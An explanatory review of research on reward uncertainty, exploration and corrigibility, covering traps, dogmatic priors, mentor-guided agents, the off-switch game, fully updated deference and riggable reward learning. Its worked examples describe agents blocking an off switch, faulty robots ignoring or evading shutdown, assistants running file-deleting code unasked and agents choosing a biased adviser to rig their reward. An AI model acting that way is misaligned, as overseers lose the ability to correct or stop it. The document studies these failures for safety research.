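An agent that expects no further evidence maximises the mixture reward, as we saw from *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post by Michael Cohen. Suppose the rewards in the running example are hidden, and the agent stops receiving evidence when it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.7. A is then worth 7, C is worth 6 and B is worth 3. The agent is still uncertain, but exploring would give it no more evidence, so it takes A in all later rounds, with a 30% chance of earning nothing from them.

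Cohen suggests that anyone who hopes uncertainty will make an agent cautious should consider expected information gain instead. He measures this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) that the agent expects between its beliefs m steps from now and its present beliefs. His intuition is that an agent that expects to learn more about its utility function will act conservatively until it has.

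Expecting to learn can make an agent either more or less cautious. Suppose the agent can choose only once, and a free perfect test will arrive in the next round. Taking C now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 10γ, so the agent waits if γ is above 0.6. But in the two-round example, where the agent can learn only by acting, the prospect of learning makes it gamble on A instead of taking the safe 6 from C.

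Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that utility uncertainty makes a difference only while something is left to learn. He uses the term because it describes the change to the program, which now has a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Cohen had asked for safety ideas in which utility uncertainty is central, and Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to two earlier attempts but said they hadn't seemed very promising.

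Shah's own doubts are about the evidence. The designer has to specify how probable each observation is under each reward function, and Shah argues that these probabilities are arbitrary and not facts about the world. If the designer chooses them badly, an observation can change the agent's beliefs without improving them, as it did for the agent that trusted a test whose result was always wrong.

Cohen also worries that the agent will stop learning too early, because its expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited describes only the limit. Cohen replied that he believed the gains over all time steps have a finite total, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t. A finite total doesn't quite guarantee this, because gains of 1/t at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with none in between, add up to 1. But it does mean that the expected gain exceeds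 any fixed positive level only finitely often. Cohen says the agent needs a pretty good grasp of its true utility function by the time learning tails off. Shah thinks the grasp can be rough, since a household robot that cleans fairly regularly is fine even if it never works out the best schedule.

### When the evidence would not change the choice

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, describe an agent that tries to learn about its environment as quickly as possible and receives no reward. They define the information it gains from an observation o about an unknown h as

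Σₕ P(h | o) · log [ P(h | o) / P(h) ].

Expected information gain doesn't measure how much an observation improves decisions. Suppose the agent in the running example can either run the 80% test or look at a coin that someone has tossed. The test yields 0.28 bits on average and is worth 2, while the coin yields a full bit but is worth nothing because it has no bearing on the rewards. An agent that maximised information gain would look at the coin. An observation with no expected information gain can't have any value, though, since it would leave the agent's beliefs unchanged.

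Sun and colleagues also show that gains from successive observations add up only in expectation. Suppose one 80% test favours the first hypothesis and a second favours the other. The first result raises the agent's probability for the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.28 bits. The second brings it back to 0.5, a gain of 0.32 bits. The gains total 0.6 bits, but the agent has the same beliefs as at the start and still takes C.

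An agent can also keep learning long after the information has stopped being useful. Sun and colleagues calculate that the expected information from T tosses of a coin of unknown bias grows in proportion to log T, so it has no upper limit. If the agent only needs to know whether heads comes up more than 60% of the time, most of the later tosses refine an estimate that is already good enough.

Even an observation that would change the agent's choice may lose more reward than it gains. But when rewards are hidden, the most reward the agent should give up to query A rises with the number of rounds, so a sufficiently patient agent will give up any fixed amount for decisive information. If a fixed loss were the only drawback of exploring, "always explore" would be nearly right for patient agents.

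### When exploring can do permanent damage

A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain. Suppose the agent in the running example can run a perfect test before it chooses, but with probability p the test permanently destroys all reward. The agent gets 6 without the test and expects 10(1 − p) with it, so it should run the test only if p is below 0.4.

Patience doesn't help here. Over n rounds the two choices are worth 6n and 10n(1 − p), so the limit on p is still 0.4. If the agent has to test by taking A for one round, with the damage coming afterwards, exploring is better only if

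5 + 10(1 − p)(n − 1) > 6n.

The limit on p is then 0.3 for two rounds and 0.39 for ten, and it stays below 0.4 however many rounds there are. More rounds make information more valuable, but they also increase how much the agent can lose.

The limit depends on how good the test is and how bad the trap is. For the 80% test, it is 0.25. If the trap gives the agent a reward of −30 in every later round instead of 0, the limit for the perfect test falls to 0.1. Small risks also accumulate. Suppose the agent needs ten tests to learn the truth and each has a 5% chance of destroying all reward. It survives all ten with probability 0.599, so the series is worth 5.99 and the agent should take C.

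Good's theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the test can take away the options the agent wanted to choose between.

Uncertainty about the reward function creates an extra difficulty, because an agent can know exactly how the world works and still not know whether an action leads to a trap. Suppose taking A once uses up the materials for B and C, so the agent must take A forever. This is the best possible outcome under the first reward hypothesis but a trap under the second. The agent expects 5 per round from A and gets 6 from C, so it should stay with C. But if taking A used up only the materials for B, the agent could still switch to C if A failed. Trying A first would then be worth 8n − 3 over n rounds, which is more than the 6n from C whenever there are at least two rounds.

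### Agents that try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens without this assumption.

Asymptotic optimality is a very general guarantee about an agent's eventual performance. Let V* be the highest expected discounted reward available from the agent's current position, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V be what its own policy is expected to earn from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, V* − V shrinks to zero in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate). It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average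 of V* − V over time shrinks to zero. Both are less demanding than low regret because they compare the agent only with what is possible from its current position, so an agent stuck where no action earns any reward still counts as acting optimally.

Few known methods of exploring achieve even this. If an agent explores at random with probability 1/t at step t, it can miss something that appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because on average it explores at just one of those steps in its whole life. Cohen and colleagues describe three Bayesian agents that do better. One uses Thompson sampling: it draws an environment from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn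 over various periods, and it achieves the strong guarantee if discounting is geometric.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's prospects in the true environment never approach maximum reward forever. If this holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, including the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually becomes unable to cause it.

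The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it gets endless opportunities to pull a lever but pulls it only five times. Imagine another environment that is identical except that the sixth pull brings maximum reward forever. The agent never pulls the lever a sixth time, so it sees the same things in both environments. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so V* − V doesn't shrink to zero. That environment is computable, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to any number of pulls, and to any sequence of actions a program could specify.

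If some sequence of actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, and the opportunity to try it keeps recurring, the agent will try it infinitely often. Its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities run out, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

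### How general is the theorem?

One objection is that incapacitation may not be so bad. An agent with secure backups in many places might lose all opportunity to destroy itself without losing anything it needs. Cohen and colleagues accept that we wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would lose many other abilities along with this one. For example, a psychiatric hospital that takes away its patients' pens to prevent self-harm also takes away their means of writing. Their argument is plausible for people, but the theorem doesn't establish it for every agent.

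The theorem also assumes that the agent must do well in every computable environment, even one where the thousandth jump off a roof brings permanent bliss. Most people feel no need to allow for such worlds. An agent that can rule them out in advance doesn't have to try everything, but it then relies on its prior, which may be wrong. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day.

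The proof also sets no timescale. It shows that an agent with endless dangerous opportunities will eventually take one that ends in disaster, but this could happen within an hour or after a billion years.

The theorem's most important limit is that it rules out one kind of guarantee, not exploration in general. An agent can be unsure what it will like and still be confident that trying it will do no lasting harm, as people are when they order an unfamiliar dish. If the agent in the running example knows that A and B are both safe to try, it has no reason to fear exploring. The theorem applies when the agent must also test whatever it believes to be deadly, in case it is mistaken. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already doubted whether weak asymptotic optimality was a good standard, because an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap. They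 also noted that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

The agent uses its own prior to calculate the gain from exploring, so it may decline to explore in a world where exploring would be worthwhile. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward and updates its beliefs by conditioning on everything it observes. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but many researchers have used it as a model of perfect general intelligence.

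In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau proved that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour because it eventually stops exploring, and extended the result to any fixed prior. An agent uncertain about its reward might therefore explore too little, although it seems that it should explore exactly as much as it needs to.

Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how this happens. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to its never paying at all. The probability that it starts paying at step i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), and γ is 0.9. At step 0, the second action pays with probability 1/4. If we scale values so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, trying it once is worth

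0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore at least once.

Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. If the agent tries it again, it will get at most 1 in the worlds where the action gives a reward at some point and at most 0.45 in the others, for an average of at most about 0.455. The sure 1/2 is better, so the agent never explores again.

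By the same calculation, the probability that the second action ever gives a reward is 1/(t + 3) after a failure at step t, and another attempt can be worthwhile only if this is above 1/11. So one failure at step 8 or later ends exploration permanently. If the action starts rewarding the agent at step 1,000, the agent will probably keep getting 1/2 forever when it could have had 1. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what their theorem implies for agents that never stop exploring.

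How long a Bayesian agent explores can depend heavily on details of its prior. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran approximations of AIXI in a small maze with one source of reward. An agent whose prior allowed for only one source stopped exploring once it found that source. Another agent treated the squares as independent, so it learned nothing about the other squares from finding the source, kept exploring, and earned less reward.

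### A prior that no experience can correct

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold ε. They call this a dogmatic prior.

To construct the dogmatic prior, they start with any mixture ξ of all computable environments that gives each a positive probability. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 from then on. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become probabilities of 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

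While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can change these probabilities. If it deviates, it expects a reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, for an average of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε at 0.01, the agent will stay with a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward, because it expects less than 1% from deviating.

In the running example, a much less extreme prior has the same effect. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the claim that doing anything except taking C will destroy all reward. By the earlier calculation, a probability of 0.4 is enough to make the agent avoid even a perfect test. Taking C gives a reward of 6 whether or not the claim is true, so the agent's probability stays at 0.5 however many times it takes C.

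Leike and Hutter describe how a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward. It can also make AIXI predict only one in three bits of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may not learn what other actions would have led to. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't include the agent's own mixture.

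One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It succeeds at predicting sequences because no threat about the future can deter it. Another is a Bayes-optimal agent in an ergodic environment with finitely many states, which is also strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective planning horizon grows without limit. It can recover from any mistake, and it has ever more time to benefit from what it learns.

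Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they have no satisfactory way to exclude them. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, and nobody has found a language that is clearly the right one. We could require that a short program translate between the chosen language and some reference language. But running the reference language on the dogmatic one takes only about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. Translating in the other direction needs a longer program, mainly because it must contain a description of the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is easy to describe. The requirement also just moves the problem to the choice of reference language.

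### Rational by its own prior, or successful in the world?

An agent is rational by its own prior if no other policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. Whether it succeeds depends on the actual world. Suppose two agents in the running example can run a perfect test that may be fatal. One assigns a probability of 0.1 to the test being fatal, and the other assigns 0.5. Each makes the choice that is rational by its own prior.

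| Agent's probability that the test is fatal | What it does | Reward per round if the test is safe | Reward per round if the test is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Runs the test | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Takes C | 6 | 6 |

Each agent does worse than the other in one of the two worlds, and neither can find out which world it is in without running the test. No rule for exploring can guarantee the best result in both worlds. More intelligence wouldn't help unless it gave the agent some other evidence about whether the test is fatal.

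Being rational under some prior is also a very weak requirement. Leike and Hutter prove that any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, comes within any chosen margin of the best possible score under a suitable universal prior. Knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal therefore tells us almost nothing about how much it will explore unless we also know its prior. They also consider Pareto optimality, which doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and penalize the alternatives.

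The usual remedy for a dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore more than the prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this advice and gives Thompson sampling as an example. The extra exploration frees the agent from the prior, but it also makes the agent try everything, including deadly actions. It can be slow even where there are no traps. In 50 runs of Aslanides's maze, Thompson sampling never found the source of reward within 50 steps, and it started much more slowly than the Bayesian agent.

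A designer therefore has to judge which mistake is more likely and which is worse. If the agent can recover from its errors, extra exploration does little harm and protects against a bad prior. If some errors are permanent, extra exploration is dangerous, and the designer would do better to improve the prior or find a safer source of evidence.

### Agents built to explore

A knowledge-seeking agent's goal is information, so it doesn't need a reward to make exploring worthwhile. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent that aims to explore its whole world optimally. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) develop a version for worlds that involve chance. This version chooses actions to maximise how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. They show that it learns to predict the consequences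 even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do.

How an agent measures information affects whether it keeps exploring. Aslanides put agents that seek unpredictable observations in a maze with a source of random noise. Like the agent in front of the television showing static, they stayed with the noise and stopped exploring. The agent that maximised information gain explored normally, because once it knows that a source is random, it learns nothing about its environment from further noise. In an interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau argues that such an agent also can't fool itself with observations it has made up, because it already knows what they contain.

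Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense if the agent would have little left to learn in the trap. But a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to avoid a place with low reward if there is still much to learn there.

A knowledge-seeking agent also has no reason to use what it learns. In the running example, it would take A or B once to find out which reward hypothesis is true. After that, it could learn nothing more from any option, so it would be indifferent between them. If it then chose at random, it would average 5.33 per round, less than it could have had from C without learning anything. Exploring is worthwhile for this agent because its goal is different, which doesn't show that an agent with the original goal should always explore.

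### Leaving risky exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs. To explore, it lets a mentor choose the action, and it learns from what the mentor does and what happens next. The mentor could be a person or an existing system. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but we must trust it to avoid the disasters that worry us.

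Mentee decides when to defer by estimating how much it would learn. It has a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. The probability that it defers at a given step is

Σₘ Σₖ [ 1/(m²(m + 1)) ] · min{ 1, (η/m) · Vₘ,ₖ },

where m runs over all positive whole numbers, k runs from 0 to m − 1 and η is a constant that the designer sets. Vₘ,ₖ is the information that Mentee would have expected, k steps ago, from following the mentor for m steps. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. Including recent values of k makes Mentee more likely to follow the mentor for a whole stretch instead of breaking off after one step.

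Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents whose planning horizon is bounded. The probability that Mentee defers shrinks to zero, and in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The first result holds because Mentee's prior contains only finite uncertainty, and if Mentee kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain infinite information. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what its own policy and the mentor's would earn, so it would notice if the mentor's were better.

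Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee can outperform its mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a 10 × 10 grid containing sources of reward and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps, while the agents that explored for themselves kept exploring until they fell into traps. The test shows the method can work, but it strongly favoured Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was.

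The guarantee is also limited. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the actions it chooses for itself may not be. It could generalise badly from what it has seen and walk into a trap because it expects a reward there. Kosoy has studied a stricter agent that takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, this agent's total regret is finite. But the agent needs a fully observable world with a finite number of states, so that it can recognise when it is in the same state again.

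Another option is to let the agent explore by itself and have the mentor veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than their own method if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent. They doubt that the mentor always can. If an agent began a long and complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, a person might not see where it was leading, even though they might never carry out that sequence themselves.

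A mentor can also make the world safer instead of choosing the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents keeping small children in places where a mistake might break an arm but not a neck. The children can then explore freely until they know enough to judge which risks to avoid.

Mentee sees its reward at every step, so its mentor only has to keep it away from traps. If the rewards in the running example were hidden, Mentee would also need the mentor's choices as evidence about which reward hypothesis was true. A mentor who moved at random between safe squares could keep Mentee alive but couldn't help it decide whether to take A or B.

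## What happens when people are the source of evidence about the reward?

A person who knows which reward hypothesis is true could tell the agent whether to choose A or B. Most designs for agents that don't know their reward function rely on someone like this to answer questions, rate the agent's work or stop it when it goes wrong. Unlike a slot machine's payouts, what a person says can depend on how the agent treats them. An agent can ask a person what is true, but it can also steer them towards an answer that makes reward easier to get.

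### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models consultation as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait so the person can press the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

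If the robot waits, the person lets it act when U is above 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of learning the sign of U, which can't be negative, by the reasoning behind Good's theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Such a robot leaves its off switch alone because it expects the person to press it only when the action would be a mistake.

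If the robot's distribution over U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ is its density. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6915 + 0.7041, or about 1.396. Now suppose the robot has learned more from other sources, so that its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation has fallen to 0.5. Waiting is then worth 1.004, so it adds only 0.004.

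A gain that small is easy to cancel out. If waiting wastes time worth 0.01, the robot with the smaller deviation should act at once. Human error can also cancel it out. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability, whatever is at stake. The robot should then wait only if that probability is below 22% when the deviation is 2, or below 0.4% when it is 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. For a normal distribution, they show that the gain from waiting is

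σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction),

where π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as U rises, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds to what is really at stake. The second is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random, as they would be if lightning operated the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

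The robot is sometimes right to overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the same calculation would also lead a robot that is confident and mistaken to overrule the person. A designer could make the robot defer more by having it treat evidence as noisier than it is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this also made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

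### The problem of fully updated deference

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn about U only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. The reference page *updated deference* generalizes this into an objection to using uncertainty about goals to make an agent accept correction. If the agent defers because people know something it doesn't, it can do better by learning what they know and then acting on its own.

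In the running example, suppose the person knows which hypothesis is true and takes C for themselves if the agent is off. The agent expects 5 from taking A at once and 6 from switching itself off. If it announces A and accepts a veto, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. But the person reaches for the switch only if the second hypothesis is true, so an agent that responds by blocking the switch and taking B expects 10.

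The person also gets 10 if one of the two hypotheses is true, but can be harmed if both are false. Suppose A and B are each actually worth −10, while C is still worth 6. The person reaches for the switch as soon as the agent announces A. Because the agent has only two hypotheses, it concludes that the second is true, blocks the switch and takes B. The person gets −10, but would have got 6 if the agent had accepted the veto.

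An agent that expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid being switched off now, because it couldn't use what it learns if it were off. *updated deference* considers several ways to remove this incentive. One is to make the agent believe that it can't learn the true utility function by watching people. But the agent defers only because it thinks people's behaviour follows that function, which would let it learn the function from them. Another is to make human behaviour ambiguous between the remaining candidates, but then the agent could probably improve on anything people could do that scores well on all of them. If no observation can show which candidate is true, the agent maximises the mixture reward and has no reason to defer.

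The page calls for an agent that believes its whole way of drawing conclusions about its goal may be faulty, even after taking that belief into account. It compares this to a decision theory dilemma in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the dilemma, but the page offers this only as a direction for research.

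Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on the problem between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. Russell argued that writing a rule for learning human values is progress even if the rule is imperfect, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he said that if the rule leads the agent to the wrong values, the agent will pursue them, and having learned them from people won't make it any easier to shut down. Russell also argued that the agent would let people switch it off, because it starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually.

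Gradual convergence helps while the agent is still uncertain. In the normal example, the agent has much to gain from deferring when the deviation is 2 and almost nothing when it is 0.5. This is a reason to expect the agent to defer early on, when mistakes about the goal are most likely, but it gives no protection if the agent converges on a false belief about the goal.

In the comments on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Rohin Shah replies that fully updated deference is a smaller obstacle than guaranteeing that the agent's hypotheses include the truth and that it reads its observations correctly. If designers could solve both problems, he would accept an agent that refused to shut down, because it would be pursuing the right goal. This seems to be the right focus, because although the objection is correct about what the agent has reason to do, whether that does any harm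 depends on the prior. But people mostly want an off switch in case they got something like the prior wrong, so an argument that assumes the prior is right doesn't remove the need for one.

### When the designer has made a mistake

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works out how much harm a mistake of this kind can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but cannot observe it. In Carey's game, one action is worth 2 − 52θ and the alternative is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot believes the first action is worth 2 + 52θ.

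The faulty robot prefers the first action whatever θ is, so nothing the person says about θ changes what it does. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses lower the person's average payoff by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off not playing. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot also prefers the first action to shutting down.

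Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order raises the value of the game to 0.9, provided the robot can't avoid the place where it would receive the order. If it can, the faulty robot does so. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch has a small downside for the robot, but fails if avoiding it has a small benefit.

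Carey's examples involve an error in the reward function, but he says they need only trivial changes to show the same problems arising from a wrong prior. Suppose the second hypothesis in the running example is true, but the designer has given the first a probability of 0.999. The agent knows that the person vetoes the wrong option 1% of the time. When the person vetoes A, the agent's probability for the first hypothesis falls only to 0.91. A is then worth 9.1, so the agent treats the veto as a slip and takes A. A second, independent veto would change its decision, but no number of vetoes would if the designer had given the second hypothesis a probability of 0.

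Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with correct beliefs about θ never lowers expected utility by departing from the person's orders. Carey questions whether designers can count on those beliefs being correct, but doesn't dispute the theorem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes the debate over whether such departures are a feature or a bug.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a CIRL agent won't keep running when a vigilant person would ask it to stop, though few real settings meet all four. The agent must be able to infer the model's hidden variable from what it observes, and it must know everything else the person has observed. It must also control whether it shuts down, and the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown.

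### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that both sides have the same payoffs. In its main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

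| Operating system | Payoff from legacy code | Payoff from modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which kind of code it has. The person should then approve only if they have version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Legacy code does little harm on the wrong system, and a person who is asked can now infer that the code is modern.

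Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. A second example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of code. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan has the assistant wait every time and averages 1. When the person sees the whole number, the best plan averages 4/3, but it requires the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also give cases in which the assistant defers less after losing information, or after gaining a limited ability to send messages.

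Under the best joint plan, more information never lowers the expected payoff, which extends Good's theorem to two cooperating players. But if the person ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals, giving them more information can make both sides worse off. The most useful positive result is that always waiting is one of the best plans if the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen. In the file example, the person would then approve only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2.

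In all these cases the assistant acts alone because this is better for the person. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so a designer may want the assistant to wait even when acting would give a higher payoff. Their model has only one round and assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and they don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

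### An adviser who gives the easier answer

So far the agent has observed people's behaviour without influencing it. But an agent that learns its values from what it sees and hears can influence which values it ends up with. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an agent as selecting the values it will come to have.

Suppose we change the running example so that B gives a reward of only 7 under the second hypothesis. A still gives 10 under the first, and C still gives 6 under both. Before choosing, the agent can consult one adviser, and it believes whatever the adviser says about which hypothesis is true. An honest adviser leads it to A half the time and B half the time, for an average reward of 8.5. Another adviser always names the first hypothesis.

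| Adviser | Average reward, judged by what the agent has learned | Average reward, judged by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Honest | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Always names the first hypothesis | 10 | 5 |
| Always names the false hypothesis | 8.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it has learned will choose the adviser who always names the first hypothesis, then take A for a score of 10. But the first hypothesis is true only half the time, so A yields an average true reward of 5. The agent would have done better to ask nobody and take C.

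The mistake is to let the adviser's words determine the reward instead of treating them as evidence about it. An agent that conditionalised on the advice would know that this adviser says the same thing whatever is true, so it would learn nothing and take C. It would also get 8.5 from the adviser who always names the false hypothesis, by believing the opposite. Its expected posterior would equal its prior whichever adviser it picked.

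### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg define this fault precisely in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. For them, a learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A process is riggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with depends on its policy. In the example above, the agent expects an equal mix of the two reward functions if it consults the honest adviser, but only the first if it consults the adviser who always names the first.

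A process is uninfluenceable if each possible environment μ has its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent learns about the reward only by learning which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The agent can choose how much to find out, but it can't change which reward function goes with the facts.

The paper illustrates the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, it is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the expected conclusion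 is the same whomever the child asks. But it is still influenceable. In an environment where the parents disagree, the child would become certain of one career by asking the mother and of the other by asking the father, so the environment doesn't determine a single reward function.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead the agent to behave badly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent will play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. Similarly, in the running example, the agent scores the adviser who always names the false hypothesis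 as highly as the honest one, and would choose the false one to save even a tiny fee.

The paper proves that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, that makes the agent behave the same way. To match the child with independent parents, the uninfluenceable process must assign a reward of 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function when both parents say banker. The child therefore acts as if the world had fixed a consistent goal for it, but nobody intended that goal.

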